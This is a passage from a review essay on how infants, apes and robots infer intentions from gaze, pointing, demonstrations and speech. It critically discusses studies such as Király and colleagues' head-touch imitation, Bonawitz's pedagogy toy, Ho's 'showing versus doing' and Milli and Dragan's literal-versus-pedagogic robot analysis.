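| Kept still, looking down | 1.20 s | Not significant |

Infants followed a woman's gaze about as well after she shivered as after she made eye contact. Szufnarowska and colleagues concluded that a central claim of natural pedagogy is false and that eye contact works by making infants pay attention. Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The p-values come from one-sided tests, and the reported effect sizes of about 0.9 fall to about 0.45 under the usual definition for comparing one group with zero. Studies with 22 infants can easily miss or exaggerate effects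 of that size.

Later results are mixed. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* (Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura, 2020) cites a study of 5- to 7-month-olds in Vanuatu that reproduced the original finding, which suggests that it does not depend on a Western style of parenting. It also cites a second experiment by Szufnarowska's group, in which six-month-olds followed the gaze equally well after eye contact, after shivering and after no signal at all. This result is a problem for both explanations, because the infants needed neither a communicative signal nor an attention-grabbing one to follow the gaze.

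In a third study, which measured the heart rates of 10-month-olds, only eye contact led infants to follow the gaze more often than chance. Eye contact also raised their heart rates, although infants looked at the actor's face for the same length of time in every condition. The higher an infant's heart rate, the more likely the infant was to follow the gaze, with or without eye contact. Looking time may therefore be a poor measure of how engaged an infant is. Szufnarowska and colleagues had relied on it to argue that shivering and eye contact attract equal attention.

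Ishikawa and colleagues, who include one of the original researchers, tried to reconcile these findings with a computer simulation. Their simulated infant learns how rewarding it is to follow an adult's gaze, and updates its estimate, $Q$, after every trial:

$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + \alpha S\,(R\,P\,C - Q_t).$$

Here $R$ is the reward for looking at the same object as the adult, and $P$ is the chance of getting it: 1 for following the gaze and 0.5 for looking at random. $C$ is the strength of the adult's signal, and $S$ is how alert the infant is. $\alpha$ limits how much the infant can learn from one trial. In the researchers' preferred version, a strong signal also makes the infant more alert. The estimate levels off after roughly 1,750 trials, and the infant then follows the adult's gaze about 75% of the time with or without a signal.

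If real infants learn this way, studies could disagree because some infants had already learned more at home than others. But the researchers assume that looking where someone else looks is rewarding. They label $C$ "communicative intent", but in the equation it only scales a reward, so the simulated infant benefits from eye contact without any idea that someone is trying to tell it something.

These experiments contradict the claim that infants follow a gaze only when someone has addressed them. Most are consistent with the weaker claim that eye contact helps at some ages and in some settings, but most are also consistent with an explanation based on attention or arousal.

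### Pointing to hidden food

Pointing is a harder test, because the watcher has to use the information. Usually an experimenter hides food or a toy in one of two containers and points to the right one. *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* (Melis, Rossano and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates of 64% for 14-month-old children and 77% for 18-month-olds, where guessing would give 50%. Great apes usually do no better than guessing, even when they badly want the food.

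Hare and Tomasello reported in 2004 that chimpanzees found hidden food more often when a competitor tried to reach the right container than when a helpful person pointed to it. Herrmann and Tomasello found a similar advantage for competitive gestures in 2006. The apes could evidently follow the direction of an arm, so their trouble with helpful pointing seems to lie in how they interpret it.

Tomasello and Call (2018) suggest in *Thirty years of great ape gestures* that apes do not expect anyone to inform them of something for the apes' benefit. On this view, an ape sees pointing as a stylised reach that the pointer makes for their own benefit, and the ape has no wish to help. As evidence, Tomasello and Call note that captive apes point to get people to hand things over, and that in the only two systematic studies of apes that had learned signs, requests made up 96% to 98% of what the apes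 signed.

This explanation is incomplete. An ape that mistook the point for a reach should still go to that container, as it does when a rival reaches for one, because the food is there either way. The efficiency assumption may explain why it does not. Someone who wanted the food would move closer and try to take it, so a person who just holds out an arm does not seem to be reaching for it. An ape that expects no help might then see the gesture as neither a reach nor a message.

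Tomasello and Call also cite an experiment by Halina and colleagues, then still in press. When an ape pointed, a person either looked at the food and did nothing or looked in the wrong place. Tomasello and Call say the apes reacted the same way to both, and so did not distinguish an unwilling partner from one who had misunderstood. But the published paper reports that the twelve apes spent longer pointing when the person had looked at the food. Halina and colleagues had not predicted this, and they concluded that apes are sensitive to where the other person is looking but point for more than one purpose.

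### Whether the comparison with children is fair

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that experiments of this kind cannot support the conclusions researchers draw about the two species. They examined nine studies that had found children superior to apes. In every one, the researchers tested apes through cage bars or mesh and children with no barrier. The children had seen people point every day, while most of the apes had grown up in institutions. The procedures also differed, and in eight of the nine studies the ages did not overlap. One study compared one-year-old children with apes aged 6 to 31.

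Some reanalyses suggest that differences in upbringing and testing conditions explain part of the gap between apes and children in pointing studies. In a study from the 1990s, children aged two and a half to three used a pointing gesture better than a group of apes did, but the two apes that had grown up among people did about as well as the children. In another study, half of the infants pointed to a toy from where they stood, while apes always walked up to the food first, but the toys were less than 2 metres away and the food was 6 metres away. When Leavens and colleagues tested 166 chimpanzees at distances similar to the infants', about half gestured from where they were. Tomasello and Call still cite the original study as evidence of a difference between the species.

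Two years before that critique, Moore, Call and Tomasello (2015), in *Production and Comprehension of Gestures between Orang-Utans*, discussed why some apes succeed with points. They note that many of these apes had human carers from an early age, and that experimenters in the successful studies often pointed from much closer to the target, where the finger itself could draw an ape to the right container. The explanation based on distance is a good one. The explanation based on carers partly supports Leavens and colleagues, since it implies that experience matters. Leavens and colleagues have shown that the experiments do not separate an ape's evolutionary history from its upbringing, though both may contribute.

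*Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* also objects that wild apes compete for food and rarely tell one another where it is, so a human helpfully pointing to food is a strange way to test them.

Melis and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing chimpanzees only with themselves. Nine chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary each had a key that would open one of two boxes, 150 centimetres apart. One box held the tools needed to get some grapes. The experimenter squatted equally far from both boxes and held one arm across her body towards the box with the tools, so that her finger was far from it. When she only pointed and looked at the box, the chimpanzees chose correctly in 53% of trials. When she also called the chimpanzee's name and imitated the grunts that chimpanzees make over food, they chose correctly in 73%. When she looked and grunted without pointing, they chose correctly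 in 46%.

The chimpanzees did not improve over the trials, which suggests that they did not learn the trick during the test. But there were only nine of them, only three did better than chance individually, and one of those three did equally well when the experimenter pointed in silence. Melis and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees understand helpful communication once someone has their attention, but the experiment does not establish this, because a name and a food grunt could rouse a chimpanzee, show that the gesture concerns food, or make clear that the person is addressing it. The researchers could separate these possibilities only by adding a noise that addresses nobody, as Szufnarowska and colleagues did with the shiver. When Moore and colleagues varied how openly a person addressed orang-utans while pointing, it made no difference.

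### Meaning or attention

If eye contact only makes infants alert, an infant who follows an adult's gaze still has to work out from the adult's behaviour what the adult intends. If infants also take eye contact as a sign that the adult is trying to show them something, they start with a strong hint about that intention. Experiments that measure only where infants look cannot easily separate these possibilities, because both predict that infants will look at the right object. Researchers need to examine what infants learn once they have looked.

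Wu, Tummeltshammer and colleagues (2014), in *Ostensive signals support learning from novel attention cues during infancy*, tested whether being addressed helps 8-month-olds learn from an unfamiliar cue. Two identical animated objects appeared in opposite corners of a screen while a sound played, and a red square flashed round one of them. In an earlier study, the square had drawn infants' eyes to the object without teaching them where to expect it. This time, a smiling woman first said "Hi baby, look at this!" without looking towards either object. Later, when infants heard the sound and saw only four empty frames, they spent 41% of their looking time on the frame where the square had flashed round the object, compared with 25% expected by chance. Infants who had seen no one before the square spent 27%.

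A third group had watched two puppets talking to each other, and spent 36%, close to 41%. This group had also looked less at the flashing square's object during training. The study therefore suggests that infants learn more after a person greets them, but it is only weak evidence that being addressed matters more than having something lively to watch. Melis and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study that found a comparable pattern in chimpanzees. They followed a gaze equally well after signals that addressed them and after other attention-getters, though calling their names made them look more at the objects in general.

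The strongest evidence that these signals carry meaning, rather than only drawing attention, comes from testing whether infants take what they are shown as general knowledge when they are addressed. In 2013, Egyed, Király and Gergely had an adult show 18-month-olds that she liked one object and disliked another. If she had addressed the infants first, they gave the object she liked to a different person who asked for one, as though it were simply the better object. If she had not addressed them, they treated the preference as hers alone. They still gave her the object she liked, so they had noticed and remembered her reaction. Greater attention does not readily explain why they drew a conclusion about the object in one case and about the person in the other from the same reaction.

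One experiment at one age is not enough to support the whole theory, and infants of that age do not pick up on every cue about whether someone is addressing them. Flatebø and colleagues had a woman interrupt a demonstration to 17- to 19-month-olds to use her phone or fiddle with her watch. They expected the phone to make the toddlers doubt that the demonstration was for them and so copy less, but the toddlers copied her equally in both cases. Ishikawa and Itakura (2024), in *The development of social learning*, also report that by 20 months children follow a gaze equally well with or without eye contact. The infants in the 2013 experiment were almost that old, yet they still responded differently depending on whether the adult had addressed them. Eye contact may therefore continue to affect what children think an adult means after they no longer need it to follow a gaze.

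## Demonstrations made in order to teach

*Social cognition* (Frith, 2008) describes two ways a mother can pass a skill to her infant. She can get on with a task while the infant watches, which may be the only way young apes learn from their mothers. Or she can teach, by deliberately showing what she knows and making sure the infant is ready to take it in. Teaching can change how she moves, and a watcher who confuses a lesson with ordinary work can misjudge what she wants.

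### The lamp switched on with the head

In 1988, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed infants a box that lit up when he leaned forward and touched it with his forehead. Many infants later did the same, although they could have used their hands. None of the infants who had not seen him do it touched the box with their foreheads.

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király changed the demonstration in 2002. A woman pretended to be cold and put a blanket round her shoulders before she lit a lamp with her forehead. Some 14-month-olds saw her do this with her hands free on the table, and others saw her do it while holding the blanket closed with both hands. *Beyond rational imitation* (Király, Csibra and Gergely, 2013) reports that 69% of infants copied the head touch when her hands had been free, and 21% when they had been occupied. In a later version of this test, human-raised chimpanzees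 copied a man's use of his foot only when his hands were free.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király used the efficiency assumption to explain the difference in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*. A woman holding a blanket has a good reason to use her head, but that reason does not apply to an infant whose hands are free. If the woman's hands are free and she still uses her head, the infant may suppose that the head has some advantage and try it.

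Király and colleagues themselves pointed out two weaknesses in this explanation. All the infants also used their hands, usually first, so those who then used their heads already knew an easier way to light the lamp. The explanation is also very hard to refute, because copying counts as a sign of rational thinking in one condition and not copying counts as a sign of it in the other.

Király and colleagues proposed instead that the infants were treating the demonstration as a lesson. The woman had looked at them and called them by name, which, according to the theory of natural pedagogy, leads infants to expect something worth learning. When she then used her head for no visible reason, they would conclude that this is how one is supposed to work the lamp. People learn many customs this way. For example, adults show children how to use a fork, although the children would find it easier to eat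 with their hands.

To test this, Király and colleagues repeated the experiment with 69 infants, but the woman addressed only some of them. The others sat on the floor with a parent, about two metres from the lamp. The woman came in, rang a buzzer to get their attention, and lit the lamp three times without looking at or speaking to them. Ten minutes later, each infant could play with the lamp. Among the infants she had addressed, more copied the head touch if her hands had been free (p = 0.018). Among the others, whether her hands had been free made no detectable difference (p = 0.489).

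The infants did not copy her movements closely. Of the 28 who copied, only three began by using their foreheads as she had. Ten used their mouths, four their noses and three a cheek, and eight only brought their heads near the lamp. They seem to have learned the rule "use your head" and followed it in their own way.

A second experiment showed that addressing infants is not enough to make them copy. When the woman called to them but stopped two centimetres short of the lamp, so that nothing lit up, they copied her much less. They copied the normal demonstration about as often a week later, whether or not she was in the room, which counts against the idea that they copied only to please her.

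### Other explanations for the copying

The infants whom the woman ignored were also sitting further away and playing with a parent, so they may have been less engaged. Király and colleagues reply that these infants watched her for about as long as the others did, but the heart-rate study of gaze following showed that looking time is a poor measure of engagement.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, argued that the blanket distracted infants. A woman wrapped up to the neck is a strange sight, and infants staring at the blanket may not take in what she does with her head. Beisert and colleagues first reproduced the original result, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when her hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were under the blanket. To give another group time to get used to the blanket, she put it on at the start of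 a five-minute warm-up and played with the infants by kicking a ball. In this group, 11 of 15 copied the head touch, although her hands were still occupied.

That last result is a problem for both theories that Gergely helped to develop. The infants had seen for five minutes that the woman could not use her hands, so they had good reason to think she was using her head only because she had to. She had also addressed all of them. On either theory, few should have copied her.

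Beisert and colleagues had less success in the other direction. They put two boxes with red smiley faces on the table to distract infants from a woman whose hands were free, and 8 of 15 infants copied her. That proportion lies between the two original results but does not differ significantly from either. Distraction also does not easily explain why the blanket made no difference to infants whom the woman had not addressed, since they saw the same blanket.

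Markus Paulus and colleagues suggested a third explanation, that infants copy an action more readily when the demonstrator's posture matches their own. They noted that infants have to put their hands on the table to lean forward without falling. They tested the explanation in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, which reports no evidence of rational inference. Infants copied most often when the woman's hands were on the table, whether empty or resting on balls. But posture cannot explain why so many of Beisert's infants copied a woman whose hands were under a blanket.

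None of these explanations accounts for all the results, and most groups had only about 15 infants. The evidence that being addressed changes what infants copy comes mainly from Király and colleagues' comparison, and nobody has shown that the effect would still appear if infants had first got used to the blanket.

### What a teacher leaves out

A demonstration can also teach through what the teacher does not do. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, built a toy out of coloured pipes with four hidden functions. One tube squeaked when pulled, another lit up, a pad played notes, and a pair of tubes contained mirrors that showed the child's face reversed. They gave the toy to 85 children aged four and five in a science museum.

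An adult introduced the toy in one of four ways. She told some children she would show them how it worked, and made it squeak twice. She did the same for others but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With a third group, she pretended to have just found the toy and to have made it squeak by accident. She showed the last group the toy without making it do anything. She then left each child alone to play.

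| How the adult introduced the toy | Time spent playing | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 s | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeak, then broke off | 180 s | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Made it squeak "by accident" | 133 s | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Showed no function | 206 s | 6.15 | Not measured | 1.15 |

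Children who were given a complete lesson explored least. Bonawitz and colleagues think the children reasoned sensibly. Someone who knows the toy and wants to explain it would show everything it does, so if she shows only the squeak, there is probably nothing else to find. This doesn't follow if she was interrupted or didn't know the toy. The interrupted adult had spoken to the children in exactly the same way as the adult who finished the lesson, so the signals alone did not make them stop exploring.

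In a second experiment with 64 children, Bonawitz and colleagues varied whom the adult was teaching. Children found an average of 0.50 other functions when she taught them directly, 0.75 when they overheard her teaching another child, and 1.31 when they overheard her teaching their own parent. They found 1.00 when she made the toy squeak for her own enjoyment. Preschoolers may assume that another child knows about as much as they do, so a lesson for that child also suits them. Someone teaching an adult might leave out things that adults already know. Bonawitz and colleagues could not rule out that children paid more attention to an unfamiliar child than to their parent.

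Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested the effect again with a similar toy and 148 Hungarian preschoolers. As before, children who had been taught a function tried fewer kinds of action, an average of 4.44 compared with 6.16 when the adult broke off. The evidence that they also found fewer other functions was weaker, because the difference was significant in a comparison with children who had received no introduction but not in the main comparison between groups.

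Zsoldos and Király also let some children find a function for themselves before the adult said "This is how this toy can be played with!" These children spent 53% of their time on that function, as much as those who had watched a demonstration, but they tried 5.75 kinds of action. This fits Bonawitz and colleagues' reasoning. Because the child had picked the function, the fact that the adult showed no others was not evidence that the toy had none. However, a further analysis found that the adult's remark reduced the variety of children's actions across both kinds of introduction.

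### Reasoning about a teacher's choices

Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths turned this kind of reasoning into a mathematical model of teaching, which Bonawitz and colleagues used to make their predictions. In the model, a teacher wants a learner to arrive at a hypothesis $h$, and chooses a piece of evidence $d$, such as an example or a demonstration. Let $L(h \mid d)$ be the probability that the learner gives to $h$ after seeing $d$, and $T(d \mid h)$ the probability that the teacher chooses $d$. The more strongly a piece of evidence would lead the learner to $h$, the more likely the teacher is to choose it:

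$$T(d \mid h) \propto L(h \mid d)^{\alpha}.$$

The teacher's probabilities add up to 1 over all the evidence available. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how selective the teacher is. At zero the teacher picks at random, at 1 the teacher picks each piece of evidence in proportion to how well it works, and at very high values the teacher always picks the best. The learner knows how the teacher chooses and applies Bayes' rule:

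$$L(h \mid d) \propto T(d \mid h) \times P(h).$$

For example, a teacher could illustrate the even numbers with 2, 2 and 2, or with 2, 18 and 202. Both fit the concept and would be equally likely if someone drew even numbers at random, but the first would lead many learners to think the concept was "the number 2".

Each formula depends on the other, so the calculation needs a starting point. The usual one is a learner who does not think that anyone is teaching. Suppose that a woman is walking to one of two goals, A or B, and that a watcher thinks them equally likely. If she wants A, she can take either of two equally good paths. One of them, the shared path, is also the only good way to B. The other, the distinctive path, leads only to A. If she wants A and has no interest in the watcher, she takes each path half the time. If she wants B, she always takes the shared path. A plain watcher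 who sees her on the shared path concludes

$$P(A \mid \text{shared}) = \frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + 1} = \frac13.$$

A watcher who sees her on the distinctive path is certain that she wants A.

Now suppose that she wants A and also wants the watcher to realise this. The distinctive path would give the watcher a probability of 1 for A, and the shared path would give 1/3. With $\alpha$ at 1, she takes the distinctive path with probability

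$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac13} = \frac34,$$

and the shared path one time in four. If she wants B, she still has to take the shared path. A watcher who knows that she is teaching, and sees her on the shared path, therefore concludes

$$P(A \mid \text{shared}) = \frac{\tfrac14}{\tfrac14 + 1} = \frac15.$$

She takes the same path in both cases, but the watcher is now more confident that she wants B, because someone who wanted to show that she was going to A would probably have gone the other way. If she in turn allows for a watcher who reasons like this, the probability that she wants A falls to 1/7, then 1/9 and so on. A more selective teacher has a similar effect. With $\alpha$ at 2, the first step lowers the probability from 1/3 to 1/11.

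The toy has the same structure. An adult who knows that it both squeaks and lights up can show the squeak alone or both functions, while an adult who knows that it only squeaks can show only the squeak. A child who sees a teacher show only the squeak therefore has reason to doubt that the toy lights up. Bonawitz and colleagues assume that an adult who is not teaching tries parts of the toy at random, so the child can infer nothing about the parts she did not touch.

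Both watchers of the woman's walk use inverse planning, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms they assume different planners. Both can infer what she wants from the distinctive path. On the shared path, their answers depend on whether they assume she was teaching, and they cannot tell from the path whether she was.

### Showing and doing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) tested whether people choose their actions in this way when they want someone to learn from them. Its two experiments each began with 60 participants from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

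The first experiment used a grid with three possible goals, two of which were near each other. Participants in the "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Those in the "show" group earned one if a partner who didn't know where the reward was did well after seeing their moves. Often two equally short routes led to a goal, but one headed toward another goal for longer. For the two goals where the route mattered, the show group took the more informative route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the do group (p < 0.001).

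Under the model, the groups had no reason to differ on the third goal, but the show group swerved more often on the way to it. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants were trying to signal that they were heading straight for it. Such a signal was unnecessary, because their partners would see which goal they reached anyway.

The second experiment gave demonstrators more to teach. Participants crossed a grid of orange, purple and cyan tiles to reach a goal. Each colour could be safe or lose them two points, which makes eight possible sets of rules. The demonstrators knew which colours were safe. Those in the show group also knew that another person would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that they would earn whatever points that person won.

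The do group took efficient routes. The show group visited a wider range of coloured tiles, stayed on them when they could have used white tiles that everyone knew to be safe, and walked back and forth between them. They made an average of 1.38 returns to tiles they had already visited, compared with 0.10 for the do group. The two groups still won about the same number of points. A person who steps on an orange tile three times is unlikely to be losing two points each time, so a watcher can infer that orange is safe.

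Ho and colleagues then gave the demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumed that the demonstrators were simply doing the task. It still came closer to the true rules when it learned from the show group than from the do group, and the same was true of demonstrations that the researchers generated from their models. A learner can therefore benefit from demonstrations meant to teach even if it assumes they are ordinary attempts at the task.

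This result depends partly on how Ho and colleagues set up the algorithm. An observer who takes the loops for ordinary behaviour could conclude that the person enjoys walking on orange tiles. The algorithm could not make this mistake because they had barred it from giving any tile except the goal a positive value. Without that restriction, demonstrations full of loops might have misled it.

### Mistaking ordinary action for teaching

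If people teach by demonstration, a learner that allows for this should learn more than one that does not. But the learner can be wrong about whether people are teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is better for a robot to make. They treat the person and the robot as players in a game in which both always receive the same payoff, and call either player "literal" if it ignores teaching and "pedagogic" if it takes teaching into account.

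They prove that the four possible pairs rank in the same order in any such game. A pedagogic robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal robot with the same person, because the pedagogic robot's behaviour is defined as the best response to someone who is teaching. A literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because teaching is defined as an improvement for the person when the robot is literal. A literal robot also does at least as well with a literal person as a pedagogic robot does, because the literal robot's behaviour is the best response to that person. The worst pair is therefore a robot that interprets the person's actions as teaching and a person who is not teaching.

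The two paths to A and B illustrate this. Suppose a robot watches the woman, then either goes to one of the goals to help her or stays put. The woman and the robot together gain 1 point if it goes to the right goal, lose 3 if it goes to the wrong one, and get nothing if it stays. After seeing the shared path, a literal robot gives A a probability of one third and stays, because going to B is too risky. A pedagogic robot gives A a probability of one fifth and goes to B. If the woman is equally likely to want A or B, the average payoffs are as follows.

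| | Woman who is teaching | Woman who is not teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that assumes teaching | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Robot that does not | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The robot that assumes the woman is teaching does badly when she is not. She often takes the shared path to A because it is as good as the other path, but the robot treats her choice as a sign that she wants B and goes there.

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is the safer choice. Their proof supports this if the designer mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome. But it compares two mismatched pairs in which both the people and the robots differ, and a designer can choose only the robot. The designer needs to know how much each robot loses by being wrong about a given person, which the proof does not establish. In the example above, a robot that wrongly assumes teaching loses 0.25, and one that wrongly assumes no teaching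 loses 0.125. If the penalty for going to the wrong goal were 2.5 points instead of 3, the losses would be 0.125 and about 0.19, respectively. A designer who thought the woman equally likely to be teaching or not should then prefer the pedagogic robot, although Milli and Dragan's ordering of the two pairs would still hold.

Their experiment is stronger evidence for the literal robot. They gave both kinds of robot the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured grids and had them guess which of the eight sets of rules was true. As expected, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, although that difference was not statistically significant.

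One reason may be that not everyone in the show group was really teaching. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so this explains only part of the result. Real demonstrators must have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

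They also gave the pedagogic robot a model of people that predicted their demonstrations better, but it did not guess the rules any more accurately. They use a small example to show how this can happen. Six people have one aim and three have another, and each gives one demonstration. Three of the nine demonstrations are ambiguous, and two of those come from the larger group. One model treats an ambiguous demonstration as equally likely under either aim. Another treats it as twice as likely under the larger group's aim, which is right for these three, but it underestimates how often that group gives a clear demonstration. The first model gives the nine demonstrations four times the probability that the second does. Yet if both models start with the two aims equally likely, the second is better at inferring people's aims from their demonstrations. It gives the correct set of aims a probability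 of about 0.15, compared with 0.125 for the first.

These results date from 2019 and come from one model of teaching, applied to simple grids and a small group of online participants. A model that described real teachers more accurately might make the pedagogic robot the better choice. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could also build robots simple enough for people to see how to teach them.

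## Saying what one intends

A speaker can state an aim outright, even one she has not begun to act on, whereas a learner has to infer what a demonstration means. The listener still has to understand the words and have some reason to believe them. Well before they know many words, infants seem to expect speech to convey a person's aims.

### What infants expect speech to do

At 12 months, infants say about three words and understand about fifty. Martin, Onishi and Vouloumanos (2012), in *Understanding the abstract role of speech in communication at 12 months*, tested what infants of that age expect when one person speaks to another. A woman sat behind a funnel and a plank and picked up the same one three times. A second woman, who had not seen this, then handled both objects. Then the two women appeared together, but the opening in front of the first was now too small for her to reach through.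 She turned to the second woman and either coughed or said "koba", a made-up word. The second woman then held out one of the objects to her.

The infants knew which object the first woman preferred, but the second woman did not. An infant who thinks the second woman learned this from hearing "koba" should look longer when she picks the other object. Other groups saw variations in which the first woman said nothing or made a pleased "oooh", or the second woman said "koba" herself. Vouloumanos, Martin and Onishi (2014), in *Do 6-month-olds understand that speech can communicate?*, later ran part of the experiment with infants half as old.

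| Age | What happened before the listener chose | Looking when she chose the other object | Looking when she chose the speaker's object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Speaker said "koba" | 20.3 s | 11.9 s |
| 12 months | Speaker coughed | 21.0 s | 24.6 s |
| 12 months | Speaker stayed silent | 24.8 s | 22.5 s |
| 12 months | Listener said "koba" | 15.3 s | 23.1 s |
| 12 months | Speaker said "oooh" | 17.5 s | 30.8 s |
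| 12 months | Speaker said "oooh", and listener had seen her earlier choices | 18.6 s | 10.9 s |
| 6 months | Speaker said "koba" | 21.3 s | 7.9 s |
| 6 months | Speaker coughed | 21.5 s | 30.8 s |
| 6 months | Speaker coughed, and listener had seen her earlier choices | 18.1 s | 9.0 s |

When the listener said "koba", the infants did not expect her to choose the object they had seen the woman pick up, presumably because the listener had no way of knowing which one it was. So they had not simply connected the sound of the word with that object. They also kept track of what the listener had seen, and if she had watched the earlier choices, they expected her to choose the right object even after a cough or an "oooh".

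Martin and colleagues had predicted equal looking times for "oooh", but infants looked longer when the listener chose correctly. They suggest that the infants recognised an attempt to communicate but thought it too vague to succeed. That may be right, but they proposed it only after seeing the result. Each infant saw a single outcome, so most of the averages come from eight infants, and the significant differences at 12 months have p-values between 0.037 and 0.050. The similar pattern at six months makes the finding more credible, although the same group ran both studies.

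The infants may have taken "koba" as a name for the object or as a description such as "the one on the left", or they may only have expected that speaking gets a person what she wants. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* tested whether the choice of word matters to infants. Infants repeatedly heard "A dax!" and saw a hand reach for a toy egg, and then heard "A pilk!". Twelve-month-olds stopped expecting the hand to reach for the egg, but did not work out that it would reach for the only other toy. Seven-month-olds ignored the change of word. Infants may therefore understand that speech informs people before they understand that different words carry different information.

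In these studies, infants had already seen the speaker get what she wanted. Vouloumanos, Onishi and Pogue (2012), in *Twelve-month-old infants recognize that speech can communicate unobservable intentions*, tested whether infants understand that speech can convey an aim the speaker has not achieved. A woman tried to put a ring on a funnel but could not reach it. Later she said "koba" or coughed to a second woman who had not seen her try. After "koba", infants looked longer if the second woman copied the failed movements than if she put the ring on the funnel, and longest if she did something else with the rings. After a cough, they looked about equally at all three outcomes.

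The infants seem to have taken "koba" to convey the speaker's own intention. The theory of natural pedagogy might suggest instead that they took it as a general lesson about what one does with funnels, so Vouloumanos and colleagues had a man make the failed attempts and a woman say "koba". Infants then looked longer when the listener put the ring on the funnel than infants did when the same person had tried and spoken (p = 0.029). When an adult addressed eighteen-month-olds, they treated her liking for an object as a fact about the object, but here the woman was speaking to someone else. The study had only eight infants in each condition.

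Infants may treat clapping, like speech, as a sign of what someone wants. In *Twelve-Month-Olds' Understanding of Intention Transfer through Communication*, Cheung, Xiao and Lai (2012) showed infants from Cantonese-speaking families two women looking at a toy lion and a toy pig. One woman spoke Japanese, clapped, read Japanese aloud from a book or did nothing, and then the other picked up a toy. Later the first woman reached for a toy. Infants expected her to choose the same toy if she had spoken or clapped, but not if she had read aloud or kept quiet. Cheung and colleagues argue that infants look for the reason behind a sound, and that someone reading aloud has a reason to speak that is unrelated to what she wants. They acknowledge that infants might instead expect people who communicate to share goals. They excluded 47 of the 117 infants they tested.

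Tauzin and Gergely (2018), in *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants*, studied communication without language. Thirteen-month-olds watched unfamiliar agents exchange sequences of tones, and inferred that an agent who knew something useful had passed it on to one who did not. They did not infer this when the agents exchanged identical sequences, which cannot convey new information, or when nothing relevant to the goal had changed. Infants do distinguish among human sounds, however. Vouloumanos (2018), in *Voulez-vous jouer avec moi?*, reports that 12-month-olds understand that people can communicate in a foreign language, and the World Economic Forum's *Babies know that other languages are for communicating* (2018) adds that humming did not lead them to expect the listener to choose correctly. By 14 months, according to Medical Xpress (2020), infants from homes with one language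 expect other people to know only one language.

Part of this may begin much earlier. In *Can you see what I am talking about?*, Marno, Farroni and colleagues (2015) showed four-month-olds a woman who looked towards the place where an object was about to appear. The infants turned to the object faster if she had first spoken normally than if they had heard backward speech or seen her lips move silently. Normal speech did not widen their pupils more than the other two conditions did, so general alertness is a less likely explanation here than it was for eye contact.

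Infants also attend to how people speak. The review *Prosody in the Auditory and Visual Domains* (Esteve-Gibert and Guellaï, 2018) cites a study in which 15-month-olds could tell from tone of voice alone whether someone had done something by accident. Chimpanzees had to make the same distinction from a man's movements when he dropped their food. Once infants understand sentences, speech can also tell them what someone believes, which they need to know to work out that person's goal. *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information* reports that infants expect an explicit statement, in this case "The ball is in the cup!", to correct someone's false belief.

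### How speakers know what they intend

If Alice tells a friend after the game that she was hoping to lose, the friend does not usually ask how she found out. Elizabeth Anscombe explained why in *Intention* (1957), arguing that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. Alice does not need to watch her hand push the chips forward to know that she is calling.

Anscombe compared a man who shops from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases differ from his own list only because of a slip, the mistake is in what he bought. If they differ from the detective's list, the mistake is in what the detective wrote. An agent's knowledge of what she is doing is like the shopping list because it guides the action, while an observer's knowledge is like the detective's record, which has to match what happens.

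The philosopher Donald Davidson objected that people can act intentionally without knowing that they are succeeding. A man pressing hard on a pad may intend to make ten carbon copies without knowing whether the tenth will be legible, but he does know that he is trying to make them. The example suggests that people are better able to say what they are trying to do than what they are achieving.

In "First Person Authority" (1984), Davidson asked why we presume that people are right about their own attitudes. Suppose Alice says "Bob has the tens", and she and her friend both know she is sincere. Alice knows what she means by the sentence, so she knows what she believes. Her friend has to work out what she means before he can know what she believes. He could be wrong about what her words mean, but she usually could not, because their meaning depends on how she regularly uses them. If she always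 said "tens" where others say "nines", "tens" would mean nines when she said it.

Davidson's argument works best for beliefs. Applied to "I was hoping to lose", it shows that Alice knows she believes she was hoping to lose. She could still be wrong about the hope, as people sometimes are about their own motives. Neither philosopher's account gives the friend a reason to think she is being honest.

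### Evidence or assurance

One answer, which goes back to David Hume, is that testimony is evidence like any other. We have found that people mostly tell the truth, so a statement makes its content more probable, much as a footprint makes it more probable that someone walked past. Before the hand, the observer thought it 10% likely that Alice wanted Bob and not the money. Suppose that an Alice who wanted Bob would confess to a friend four times in five, and that an Alice who wanted money would make the same confession, as a joke or to save face, one time in twenty. Then

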